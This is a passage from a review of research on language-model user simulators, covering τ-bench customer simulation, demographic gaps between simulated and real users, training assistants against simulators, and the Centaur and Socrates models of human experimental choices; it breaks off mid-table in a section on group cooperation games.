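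Their own survey of the persona prompts suggests who is missing. They searched the prompts for typical job titles from each major group in the US government's classification of occupations. They found 90–100% of the titles in law, education and computing, but 38% of those in factory production, 29% in healthcare support and 18% in personal care. A match means only that the title appears in a persona prompt, often one that GPT-5.4 mini wrote. The person who wrote the text may not have had that job.

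## Simulated customers in the testing and training of AI assistants

Companies that build customer-service agents and other AI assistants use simulators because testing and training take more conversations than people can easily supply. Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, paid people about $10,000 to hold 909 conversations with nine assistants, or roughly $11 per conversation. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, needed about 100,000 conversations to train one small assistant, which would have cost over a million dollars at that price. Developers can also use a simulator to give every new version of an assistant the same request, and an early version's mistakes, such as cancelling the wrong order, don't affect real customers.

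### How τ-bench works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used test of this kind. An AI agent serves the customers of an online shop (115 tasks) or an airline (50 tasks). It can look up and change database records and must follow the company's written policy. A second model, originally GPT-4, plays the customer according to an instruction the agent cannot see. In one task the customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only the return or the exchange is possible, the customer prefers whichever saves more money, but wants to know how much each would save. The instruction adds that Mei Davis is in debt, sad and "very brief".

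When the customer ends the conversation, a program checks whether the database matches the one correct outcome and whether the agent gave the required information. In Mei Davis's case, the agent must have returned the bottle and mentioned the amounts 54.04 and 41.64. Yao and colleagues rewrote each instruction until it allowed only one outcome, which makes objective scoring possible but leaves out customers who haven't decided what they want.

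### Real people in the customer's role

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, the study that supplied the customer-service test for OSIM-8B, Zhou and colleagues compared real people with 31 simulators on the 165 τ-bench tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was the agent in every test. Their User-Sim Index averages six scores, with the agreement between groups of people as the ceiling.

| Part of the index | What it compares | People | GPT-4o |
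|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Length, politeness, dashes, repetition | 87.4 | 31.5 |
| Disclosure | How much information customers give, and how early | 97.9 | 84.4 |
| Clarification | Questions and expressions of doubt or certainty | 88.0 | 74.6 |
| Reaction to errors | Emotion, accusations, changes of tactic | 93.5 | 72.4 |
| Outcomes | The agent's success rate on easier and harder tasks | 91.9 | 90.4 |
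| Ratings | Survey answers about the same conversations | 97.4 | 73.7 |
| Whole index | | 92.7 | 71.2 |

Each of the first four scores averages several comparisons of the form

$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H}$$

where $M$ is the simulator's rate of some behaviour and $H$ is the human rate. For example, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's, which gives a score of 6.7.

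Style accounts for over 40% of GPT-4o's total shortfall against people, while outcomes account for almost none of it. A simulator can therefore have a low index mainly because it doesn't write like a customer. More capable models did not reliably score higher. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7.

Simulated customers typically gave more information at once than people did. When asked for a name and postcode, one participant typed just those, while GPT-4o answered in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. UserLM averaged 4.8 details per message, such as order numbers and email addresses, compared with 2.6 for people.

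Simulators expressed doubt either more or less often than people. GPT-4o hedged in 14.6% of its messages, twice as often as people, even when its instructions were clear. UserLM hedged in 3.0% of its messages and used phrases of certainty in 10.6%, while people used such phrases in 1.0%.

When the agent opened the wrong booking, one participant bluntly repeated that it was the wrong reservation. In the same task, GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologised, asked for help and moved on to another request. Across all messages, not only those that followed an error, GPT-4o changed tactics more than twice as often as people did (19.1% against 8.4%) and used less accusatory language. On a subset of 50 tasks, GPT-5 mini used emotional language as often as people did, in 1.3% of messages, and changed tactics less often.

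The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with real people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that such simulators put agents in an "easy mode". It succeeded less often than with real people when paired with the four models trained specifically as simulators or for human-like conversation, including UserLM and HumanLM. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower rates to these models' difficulty following complicated instructions. The agent's success rate alone does not show how realistic a simulator is.

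The benchmark's scoring also disagreed with participants' judgments. Participants considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench marked as failures, and not fully successful in 33% of those it marked as successes. Participants may be wrong, since a customer may not notice that the agent has changed the wrong record. But a company that relies on the automatic score alone will not learn which customers leave dissatisfied.

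### Customers whom the simulation misrepresents

The choice of simulator can change an agent's score. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent completed 67.0% of the retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who switched simulators between two tests could mistake this difference for an improvement in the agent.

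The researchers then had people from four countries play the customer in 18 tasks, with about 40 participants in most groups. They had chosen three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, based on how many times out of five, from zero to five, the agent had succeeded with a simulated customer. This selection set the agent's average success rate with simulated customers at 50%.

| Real customers | Agent's success rate | Average gap from simulation across difficulty levels |
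|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| Standard American English, aged 55 or over | 52.1% | 14.5 points |
| African American Vernacular English, aged 55 or over | 33.4% | 20.5 points |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

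The simulation gave about the right success rate for speakers of Standard American English, but overstated it by nearly 11 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and by nearly 17 for the oldest speakers in that group. The difference between the two dialect groups remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. But the oldest group had only 22 people, and the differences between countries were not significant.

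It is unclear why the agent served one dialect group worse. All the Standard American English speakers were white and all the African American Vernacular English speakers were Black, so the study cannot separate the effect of dialect from that of other differences between the groups. The two groups' messages were about equally long and polite. The agent more often took the right action but got details wrong, such as which item to choose, for speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.0% of conversations, against 25.2% for speakers of Standard American English).

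Some of the difference between the simulated and human results is probably due to how the researchers chose the tasks. With US participants, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of conversations on the hardest tasks, which it had failed in all five simulated attempts. When tasks are selected because an agent failed them five times, it will probably do somewhat better on the next attempt, even with the same simulator. But this selection effect can't explain why success fell from 60% to 39.0% on moderately difficult tasks, or why groups given the same tasks had different results.

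Conversations with human participants also failed for different reasons than those with simulated customers. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the human failures, compared with 40.0% of the simulated ones. The participants were following someone else's script and could misread what they were supposed to want, which a real customer is unlikely to do, so both studies may underestimate how well agents do with real customers. But a useful agent still has to cope with real customers who forget things, explain them badly and give up.

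An assistant tuned to patient, articulate and compliant simulated users may fail real ones, and the failure may not show in a benchmark score. The risk is greatest for people who communicate least like the simulated users, because the test includes no one like them. A company could report a success rate of 50% without knowing that the rate was 33% for some customers.

### Why assigning a persona is not enough

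Telling a simulator to behave more like a real customer can make it less realistic overall. When Zhou and colleagues prompted GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors, the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But messages expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and emotional language became rarer.

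A single change to the prompt may make a simulator represent one group better and another worse. When Seshadri and colleagues limited the simulator's politeness, the gap from real customers narrowed for Indians, Kenyans and speakers of African American Vernacular English, but widened for Nigerians and speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulator a typical local name and a city narrowed the gap by 7.9 points for India and widened it by 8.6 for Kenya.

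Simulators can also fail to follow the persona they are given. In *Models are Worse at Persona-Following than You Think*, Pruksachatkun, Wu and Xiong (2025) had the open model Mistral Small 3.1 play laptop shoppers. Each shopper had a personality, a level of technical knowledge, a set of preferences and features that would rule a laptop out. In 65% of 40 conversations, the model made at least one critical error, such as failing to mention its requirements or making a decision that contradicted them.

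The test was small and covered only one small model, though the researchers had picked that model because it did better than proprietary models in early trials. The model's errors are more serious than excessive politeness. If a simulated shopper agrees to buy a laptop that its persona rules out, a developer will count a purchase that the real shopper would not have made, even if the conversation sounds natural.

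### Training assistants against simulators and testing them on people

To evaluate simulators, Suh and colleagues trained copies of the same assistant against different ones and then checked which copy real people preferred. By this standard, a simulator is useful if training with it makes the assistant better for people, whether or not its messages look human.

All the simulators in the main comparison used Qwen2.5-14B and received a short summary of what a real WildChat user wanted. The first was an assistant told to play a user who is vague at first and makes occasional mistakes. The second opened with the real user's first message and role-played the rest. The third did the same in a randomly chosen style, such as impatient or careless with spelling. The fourth also opened with the real first message, but was fine-tuned on real users' messages, much like Naous and colleagues' UserLM.

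The assistant, a small model called Qwen2.5-3B, talked to a simulator for up to five turns. It was trained by reinforcement learning, with helpfulness scores from two model judges as the reward. The judges and scoring instructions were the same for every simulator.

In the human test, 283 people worked on a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing. For at least five turns, they saw replies from two of the assistants side by side, chose the better one and continued from it. The researchers also ran WildBench, an automatic test in which other models judged replies to 1,024 real conversations against a list of requirements. Ties count as half a win in the table.

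| Simulator used in training | WildBench requirements met | Wins against the untrained assistant, WildBench | Wins against the untrained assistant, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained assistant) | 51.1% | | |
| Role-play | 53.6% | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-play after a real first message | 56.6% | 59.9% | not tested |
| The same, with varied styles | 57.7% | 61.3% | not tested |
| Fine-tuned on real users | 61.5% | 68.4% | 58.1% |

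People showed no clear preference between the assistant trained against the role-playing simulator and the untrained one (50.6%, within the margin of error of 50%). They preferred the assistant trained against the fine-tuned simulator to both the untrained assistant and the one trained against role-play (57.3% over the latter). Participants often described its writing as more personal and natural, though some found it too long. On WildBench, its advantage over the role-play-trained assistant was largest in creative writing, and the two did not differ significantly in mathematics or programming.

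The human test doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned simulator also started from real first messages and the role-playing simulator it was compared with did not. On WildBench, the real first message accounts for 3.0 of the 7.9 points between the assistants trained against these two simulators. Fine-tuning probably accounts for most of the rest, because the assistant trained against the fine-tuned simulator also did better than the two trained against role-play that started from real first messages.

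Using a larger model as the simulator helped only when the researchers fine-tuned it. Assistants trained against fine-tuned simulators with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8% of the requirements. Replacing the best role-playing simulator with newer models of 14 and 32 billion parameters brought no significant gain.

Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant without a simulator. During training, it wrote the next reply in recorded real conversations, and the same judges scored each reply. It met 61.0% of the WildBench requirements, almost as many as the assistant trained against the fine-tuned simulator and more than any trained against role-play. WildBench suits this training method because it also tests single replies to recorded conversations, and the simulator-trained assistant did slightly better in full simulated conversations. But people did not test the assistant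 trained without a simulator, so the experiment doesn't show that training with a simulator produces a better assistant for them than training on recorded conversations.

These results complicate the case against word-by-word imitation. Fine-tuning on real responses made Qwen3-8B worse at matching particular people's opinions on Humanual, yet here it produced the most useful simulator. The tasks differ because an assistant in training has to meet a realistic variety of users, and it matters little whether any simulated user says what one particular person would have said. The realism measures that best tracked a simulator's usefulness included closeness in meaning to the real message and ending conversations at the right time, while capitalisation and word length did not track it.

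The experiment provides limited evidence of harm. Training against the role-playing simulator did not make the assistant worse for people, but it used a great deal of computing and the improvement appeared mainly in simulation. The assistants were small, people used them only for writing tasks in English, and Suh and colleagues did not test customer service, where a mistake can cost someone a refund.

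### Can an imperfect simulator still rank assistants?

A developer comparing two assistants may not need accurate success rates, because an error that is the same for both doesn't change which one ranks higher. The studies by Zhou and by Seshadri cannot show whether simulators' errors are the same across assistants, because each study tested only one assistant with real people.

Studies with several assistants give this argument some support. Dou and colleagues compared ratings of nine assistants after conversations with people and after conversations with simulated users. A correlation of 1 would mean that both sets of ratings ranked the assistants in the same order. A simulator without a detailed profile reached 0.61 for maths tutoring and 0.55 for writing documents. With profiles of the users' knowledge, preferences and style, the figures rose to 0.77 and 0.70. However, the researchers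 extracted these profiles from the same conversations the simulator was meant to reproduce, which a developer testing a new product would not have. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) used the same human ratings and found that trained simulators' ratings agreed with them better than prompted simulators' ratings did.

Agreement between simulators can give false confidence in their accuracy. In *EIBench* (2026), a test of how well assistants handle users' emotions, the rankings of assistants by two simulators from different companies had a correlation of 0.93, but their correlations with a human ranking were 0.82 and 0.70. People ranked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 several places lower than the simulators did.

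A correct ranking may also have little to do with realistic behaviour. *AutoSim* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026) had a simulated user judge the results of twelve search systems, and compared its ranking with one based on assessments for the US standards agency NIST. The two rankings put about 83% of pairs of systems in the same order on the 2023 data, and about 95% on the data from 2024 and 2025. Yet the simulator's messages averaged 37.5 words, compared with 12.8 for real users. The ranking was correct because the model was good at recognising relevant passages, and removing its persona made no real difference. *SimEval-IR* (2026), a study of simulated searchers, found almost no relationship across two datasets between how well a simulator passed for human and how well it ranked systems. A better guide was how closely it matched how far people click through results.

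A company deciding whether to release a system needs to know how good it is, not only how it ranks against others. In a second experiment by Zerhoudi and colleagues, simulated users wrote the search requests themselves. When real users' requests retrieved no relevant passage, the prompted simulator's requests retrieved one 57% of the time, because they were more complete. Where real users found little, the simulator overestimated the quality of the results by 0.136 on a scale from 0 to 1. Telling the simulator to be brief reduced this error to 0.087, and fine-tuning it on real users' requests reduced the error to 0.014, which is indistinguishable from zero.

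A simulator can misrank assistants once developers train one of them against it. In the experiment by Suh and colleagues, the judges gave the untrained assistant 68.5 out of 100 in conversations with the role-playing simulator, and the assistant trained against that simulator 88.5. People found the two equally good. Even when the fine-tuned simulator played the user, the judges scored the trained assistant 12 points higher than the untrained one. The same judges had been used in training, so the assistant may have adapted to both the judges and the simulator. A simulator that ranks independently developed assistants fairly well may therefore be a poor guide to whether training against it has worked.

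Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each area to check that the ranking and main conclusions hold. The results by dialect suggest choosing those people carefully, because a check with only Standard American English speakers would have found almost the same average success rate as the simulation.

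## Centaur, Socrates and the replaying of human experiments

Most of the simulators described so far learned from text that people wrote, and much of their improvement was in wording. Centaur and Socrates instead learned from experiments in which participants pressed a key or picked a number on a scale. Slang and typos don't help a model predict a key press, so success here can't come from imitating how people write, though it may come from other shortcuts.

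### How Centaur works

*Centaur* (Binz, Akata et al., 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) converted 160 psychology experiments into text. The resulting dataset, Psych-101, records 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in tasks such as gambling, memory, categorisation and planning. Each training example is the transcript of one person's whole session. In a gardening task, for instance, the instructions ask the participant to learn which trees grow well in each of two gardens. For each trial, the transcript then gives the tree's leafiness and branchiness, the key the participant pressed to plant or reject it, and the resulting points.

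The researchers built Centaur by supervised fine-tuning of the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, with a training objective that covered only the participants' choices. It gets no persona prompt, so it can learn about a participant only from that person's earlier choices in the session.

The scores below are the average negative log probability that each model gave to people's actual choices, so lower is better.

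| Test | Centaur | Llama before training | Specialised cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Gambling task with a third option added | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a new subject | 1.65 | 1.92 | |

A score of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama. The specialised models are formulas that psychologists have developed for particular tasks, and Centaur beat them in all but one of the familiar experiments. But Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that the specialised models were at a disadvantage, because psychologists usually fit them to each individual separately and this comparison did not.

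The tests with new tasks vary in difficulty. The new story replaced spaceships with magic carpets but kept the task the same. In the gambling task, the specialised model did hardly better than guessing among three options, which would score 1.10, so beating that model means little. On logical reasoning, the typical probability assigned to the actual answer rose only from 15% to 19%.

### Does Centaur use the task or only the pattern of choices?

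A person's choices are partly predictable from their earlier ones, even without knowing the task, because some people tend to repeat their last choice and others tend to alternate. Xie and Zhu (2025) argued in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that Centaur exploits such patterns, since it stayed fairly accurate on some tasks when given only a participant's past choices.

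In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2026) retested Centaur on the four tasks where it had done best. They removed the instructions, kept only the choices, or replaced the instructions with one to always output J. Without the instructions, or with the replacement, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks. With only the choices, it did so on two. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur doesn't really understand the instructions and relies on superficial cues. However, its predictions were best with the intact transcript on every task, so it must have used some of the missing information.

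The order to output J is a weaker test than it seems. The test measured how well Centaur predicted people's choices, right or wrong, although Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reported that Centaur went on choosing the correct answers. In the altered transcripts, participants appear to be told to press J and then often press something else, so a model trained to predict their choices should predict that they will keep ignoring the order. Removing the instructions also leaves a good deal of information, since each trial of the gardening task still describes the tree and the points.

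Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, removed these kinds of information step by step. They trained smaller models on Psych-101 in much the same way, and tested eight of them on 27 experiments. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived each change:

$$R = \frac{\ln k - \text{score with altered transcript}}{\ln k - \text{score with full transcript}}$$

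Here $k$ is the number of options and $\ln k$ is the score for guessing, so $R$ is 1 if nothing is lost and 0 if the model does no better than guessing.

| Transcript | R |
|---|---|
| Complete | 1.00 |
| Instructions removed | 0.84 |
| Details of stimuli and feedback also replaced with vague phrases | −0.12 |
| Only a minimal instruction and the choices | −0.26 |

These models therefore depended mostly on what participants saw and how their choices turned out. This is good evidence against the claim that this kind of training teaches only patterns of choices, but it comes from models of at most 14 billion parameters, not from Centaur. The negative values are also hard to interpret. A model that does worse than guessing is making confident mistakes, probably because the altered transcripts look like nothing it has trained on. A model trained only on sequences of choices might predict people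 better from those sequences.

Oh and Gobet also found that much of what these models learn is specific to the experiments in the training data. All 14 models they trained beat the best untrained model on familiar experiments, but only three did so on 18 unfamiliar ones. Model size hardly mattered for familiar experiments, where a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match their reproduction of Centaur, but it mattered much more for unfamiliar ones.

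Live Science asked Centaur's developers about Liu and Ding's findings but had no response by publication. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who took part in neither study, told the outlet that four tasks don't refute the research programme but do "shift the burden of proof". In a later study of assistant tuning, published in 2026, Centaur developer Binz and colleagues tested the model on new experiments and found that it predicted people better than Llama did, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. Memorising the old experiments would not explain this, but a general tendency to expect repeated choices might, because people repeat their choices in new experiments too.

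### Predicting the next choice and playing alone

A more serious problem for anyone who wants to replace participants is that Centaur's main tests had it predict one choice at a time, after seeing the person's real choices up to that point. Suppose someone picks option A for 55 trials, notices that B now pays better, and picks B for the remaining 45. A rule that always predicts a repeat of the last choice is right on 98 of the 99 trials after the first, but it would never switch if it played the game by itself.

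Namazova and colleagues therefore had Centaur play three tasks alone, with its own choices fed back into the transcript. In the first, one option paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these odds swapped after 50 trials. Centaur adapted only weakly, and in some runs it never switched. Llama without Centaur's extra training predicted individual choices less accurately but switched more convincingly. This comparison used choices from a standard learning formula, not from people, so it doesn't directly show how humanlike Centaur's behaviour was.

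The other two tasks used human data. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where participants must discover a sorting rule and notice when it changes, Centaur made far more errors than people did. In a gambling task from Centaur's training data, people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one, because they have longer to use what they learn. Centaur did not show this pattern, although Binz, Akata and colleagues had reported that it explored about as much as people did in the same task. They had estimated each player's tendency to explore, whereas the later analysis plotted how often players chose the better option. It is unclear whether this difference in method explains the disagreement.

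Two of Centaur's developers, Binz and Schulz (2026), have since adopted the stricter test in *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*. They call accurate prediction necessary but not sufficient, and also have their new model, CORE, play the experiments alone. CORE is a small network built from a few established ideas about memory, such as storing only what it failed to predict. It predicted choices better than Centaur in 47 of 62 studies, although it had trained on data from participants in all of these studies and Centaur may not have. When it played alone, it reproduced 50 of 67 published effects, including all 11 about exploration but only 7 of 12 about language and social judgment, where people use knowledge from outside the laboratory.

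Other critics object to treating Centaur as a model of the mind. O'Grady (2025) reports in *Science* that it can recall more digits than people can. *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) argues that Centaur predicts how a story about someone in an experiment continues, rather than taking part in the experiment itself. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also questions whether matching behaviour implies human-like cognition. These are reasonable objections to Centaur as a theory of cognition, but a simulator can work differently from people as long as it behaves like them. The digit recall is a problem for a simulator too, because it is a difference in behaviour.

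### Socrates and social science experiments

Most of Centaur's tasks are abstract. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained the Socrates models on questions closer to those pollsters ask. The dataset, SocSci210, contains 2.9 million responses by 400,491 people to 210 US experiments. Each prompt starts with an instruction to pretend to be someone of a given age, gender, race, ideology, income and so on. It then gives the text the participant read, such as a news item about young Americans' lack of savings, and a question, such as how worried the person is about the economy on a scale from 1 to 7. The model learns to answer with the number the participant chose.

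The researchers trained on 170 of the studies and tested on the other 40. In the table, accuracy is 100 minus the average error for individuals, with error measured as a percentage of the scale. Distance, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how far the simulated distribution of answers is from the real one.

| Model | Accuracy | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer equally likely | 61.2 | 0.203 |
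| GPT-4o | 72.9 | 0.174 |
| Qwen2.5-14B before this training | 72.9 | 0.205 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, supervised fine-tuning (Socrates) | 69.5 | 0.151 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained on contrasting pairs | 74.0 | 0.181 |
| Human ceiling, from resampled answers | | 0.125 |

Kolluri and colleagues emphasise that fine-tuning reduced the distance between the model's answers and people's by 26%. The model before fine-tuning was a weak baseline, since it was no closer to people's answers than a rule that makes every answer equally common. Socrates closes two-thirds of the gap between that rule and the ceiling, and GPT-4o closes a little over a third.

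The ceiling looks too lenient. On a yes-or-no question, a distance of 0.125 is a gap of 12.5 percentage points, which is typical when resampling the answers of about ten people. SocSci210 averages more than 480 responses for each combination of treatment and question. Unless many of the combinations tested had very few responses, real samples should agree much more closely, and Socrates is further from the true ceiling than the comparison suggests.

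Accuracy in predicting individuals' answers fell from 72.9 to 69.5 as the distribution improved, as one would expect if fine-tuning had made the model more like the sampling simulator in the example of groups A and B. For the contrasting pairs, the researchers paired people who had answered the same question differently and trained the model to prefer the answer of the person described in the prompt. This gave the best predictions of individuals but a less realistic distribution.

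The largest gain came when a model had been trained on other treatments from the same experiments. For Llama 3 8B, the distance on a new treatment fell by 71%, from 0.219 to 0.063. A researcher who has tested several messages on people and wants to screen another is in this position. But many treatments hardly change people's answers, so reusing the answers from earlier treatments might also do well, and the reported baselines don't include that comparison. The scores also don't measure treatment effects, and Li and Ji found that a model can predict answers well and still get these effects badly wrong.

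Fine-tuning narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-predicted demographic groups by 10.6%, so most of it remained. All the participants were from the US, and all the questions had fixed answers.

### What a matching result shows

Small effects also make it easy to overrate a simulator that seems to reproduce an experiment. Researchers often count a simulated effect as a match if it is within some margin of the human effect, after allowing for statistical uncertainty. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* asks whether a rule that always predicts no effect would pass the same test. It would pass whenever

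$$|b| + 1.645 \times SE < \delta$$

where $b$ is the human effect, $SE$ its standard error and $\delta$ the margin. In one experiment, 4,003 Americans either did or did not read that 79% of the population thinks people should try to fight global warming. The message changed their intentions to speak up about the issue by 0.007 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.028. The left side comes to 0.053, so with a margin of 0.10 the rule passes before anyone has run a simulation. Simulated participants played by Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed an effect of 0.028 and also passed, but this is no evidence that the model responds to the message as people do.

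The same message changed people's beliefs about social norms by 0.351 standard deviations, but changed simulated participants' beliefs by only 0.065. The simulation was more accurate about whose beliefs changed most. In both groups, the more participants had underestimated public support, the more their beliefs rose, and the relationship was similarly strong (−0.162 in the simulation and −0.182 among people).

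In a well-known result, GPT-4's predictions of 156 effects from US survey experiments correlated at 0.81 with the real effects, and 58 of them were within 0.20 standard deviations of the real effect. But the rule that predicts no effect matched 72 by the same margin, including 42 of GPT-4's 58. The remaining 16 are better evidence for GPT-4, because a simulator that ignored the treatments would be expected to match only 1.58 of the effects that the rule missed. GPT-4 was also better at ranking the effects than at judging their size. Its squared error was 10% lower than the rule's, and multiplying its predictions by a factor estimated from the other studies made it 66% lower.

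A researcher should therefore choose the outcome and the margin in advance, and check that the human data are precise enough for a match to be informative. The simulator should also show an effect in the expected direction, and its baseline must leave room for that effect. In an experiment on group discussions, a facilitator helped people bring up 2.9 more of 30 facts. Sonnet's groups brought up 27.24 facts without a facilitator, so they could have gained at most 2.76.

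A model can get the direction of a human effect right and its size very wrong. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, reran a study in which 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines, some of them with an AI-generated credibility label. The labels had a significant effect on people and on all three models tested, so a study that reported only whether the effect replicated would count all three as successes. But whether a headline had a label accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in people's ratings, 0.2% in GPT-5.2's, and 16.8% in a small Llama model's.

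Averages over many experiments can also hide which findings a simulator reproduces. Liu and colleagues, whose scores for direction and size appeared earlier, compare simulators with people on 45 separate hypotheses in a benchmark called HumanStudy-Bench. For a hypothesis that is either true or false, the agreement score is

$$\pi_h \pi_a + (1-\pi_h)(1-\pi_a)$$

where $\pi_h$ is the probability that the effect exists given the human data, and $\pi_a$ the same probability given the simulated data. If the first is 95% and the second is 60%, the score is 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.59. A version for effects with a direction also penalises a simulator that gets the effect backwards. Averaged over all the tests, the score is the share in which people and simulator can be expected to support the same conclusion. Even with the best simulator, about four in ten conclusions would differ.

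Changing the persona can help with one kind of experiment and harm another. When Liu and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash's simulated participants a backstory instead of only demographics, agreement rose from 0.62 to 0.67 in studies of individual thinking but fell from 0.45 to 0.20 in strategic games.

Liu and colleagues scored only hypotheses with support from later human studies, because a simulator shouldn't lose points for failing to reproduce a false finding. Even for real effects, though, the original size may be a poor target. Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, in which people took more risks when the same options were described as losses, found an effect size of 1.05. The follow-ups that Liu and colleagues list found effects from 0.31 to 0.97, on slightly different scales. A simulator that gave exactly the original figure may have memorised the published result.

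### When the published study is in the training data

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes the result it is supposed to predict. Descriptions of Tversky and Kahneman's experiment are all over the internet, so any large language model has probably been trained on some. This makes a success on HumanStudy-Bench hard to interpret. The many failures show that training on descriptions of a finding is often not enough for a model to reproduce it, perhaps because a model playing a participant doesn't connect the question it is asked with the paper.

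A model can also recognise a study without remembering its results. Claude Sonnet 5.5 recognised the climate experiment every time, but when asked without a persona, it never reproduced the published figure for public support. Recall of that number therefore probably doesn't explain its answers. A model that recognises an experiment may still guess what the researchers hoped to find and answer accordingly.

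Kolluri and colleagues held out whole studies, which keeps the results out of the fine-tuning data but not out of the pretraining data. The experiments in SocSci210 are public, so Qwen's pretraining data may include papers about the 40 test studies. This matters more for claims about how well Socrates would predict a new experiment than for the comparison between Socrates and Qwen without fine-tuning, since both had the same pretraining.

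CORE avoids this kind of contamination because its training data contained only transcripts of experiments, not the papers about them. But those transcripts included other participants in the experiments it was tested on, so its 50 reproduced effects don't show that it could predict the results of new experiments. The cleanest test would be to record a simulator's predictions before running the experiment on people.

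### How a group can match when its members do not

Even without contamination, a simulated group can match the overall result of a human group while its members behave differently from individual people. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) repeated a large human experiment with language models as the players. Over 600 players were linked in a network and repeatedly chose to cooperate or defect, with each choice applying to all of their neighbours. If two neighbours both cooperated, each earned 7 units. If only one cooperated, the defector earned 10 and the cooperator got nothing. If both defected, neither got anything. The researchers called the two choices green and brown to make the game harder to recognise as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

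Cooperation among people fell in the early rounds and then levelled off. It was about as common in a regular network, where everyone had four neighbours, as in an irregular one, where players had between two and 16. A population of players run by Meta's Llama 4 reproduced both patterns. The researchers had picked Llama 4 from nine models because its average cooperation rate on the regular network was closest to the human one, so the match is partly a result of selection. The match was only approximate, as the table shows. The spread is the standard deviation of individual players' cooperation rates, in percentage points.

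| Network | People: average (spread) | Llama 4: average (spread) |
|---|---|---|
| Regular, same neighbours throughout | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.1% (6.9) |
| Irregular, same neighbours throughout | 40.5% (15.8) | 31.4% (14.8) |
| Regular, neighbours reshuffled each round | 29.2% (20.9) | 23.8% (4.7) |
| Irregular, neighbours reshuffled each round | 32.2% (20.9) | 36.1% (8.9) |

The human groups contained both habitual cooperators and habitual defectors, while most of the simulated players behaved much alike. Giving the simulated players different personas made no real difference. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also compared the distribution of individual cooperation rates with that of imaginary players who had no strategy and cooperated at random, but had the advantage of being set to the average human rate. In two of the four conditions (the irregular network with fixed neighbours and the regular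 one with reshuffled neighbours), these random players were closer to people than Llama 4 was.

The simulated players also responded differently to their neighbours. People were more likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours had just cooperated, and this relationship depended on their own choice in the previous round. Llama 4's players often reacted more strongly to their neighbours' choices. In the regular network with fixed neighbours, those who had just defected became less likely to cooperate as more of their neighbours cooperated, the reverse of the human pattern. Among those who had just cooperated, the simulated probability of cooperating again typically differed from the human one by about 40 percentage points. Replacing a fifth of the players with random ones reduced this error to about 25 points, so the simulated players' lack of human inconsistency explains only part of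 the difference.

These findings are compatible with a similar group average because the average adds up the choices of many players and many rounds. A cooperation rate of 40% can mean that four people in ten always cooperate, or that everyone cooperates four times in ten. Different rules can also balance out. Suppose, to leave the neighbours aside, that players cooperate with probability $a$ if they cooperated in the previous round and with probability $b$ if they defected. If a share $x_t$ cooperates now, the share in the next round will be

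$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + b\,(1-x_t)$$

and the group settles where the two are equal, at $x = b/(1-a+b)$. Many combinations of $a$ and $b$ give the same result. The table shows two invented groups, and what happens if an incentive makes players who have just cooperated 20 percentage points more likely to do so again.

| | Cooperates after cooperating | Cooperates after defecting | Long-run cooperation | Long-run cooperation with the incentive |
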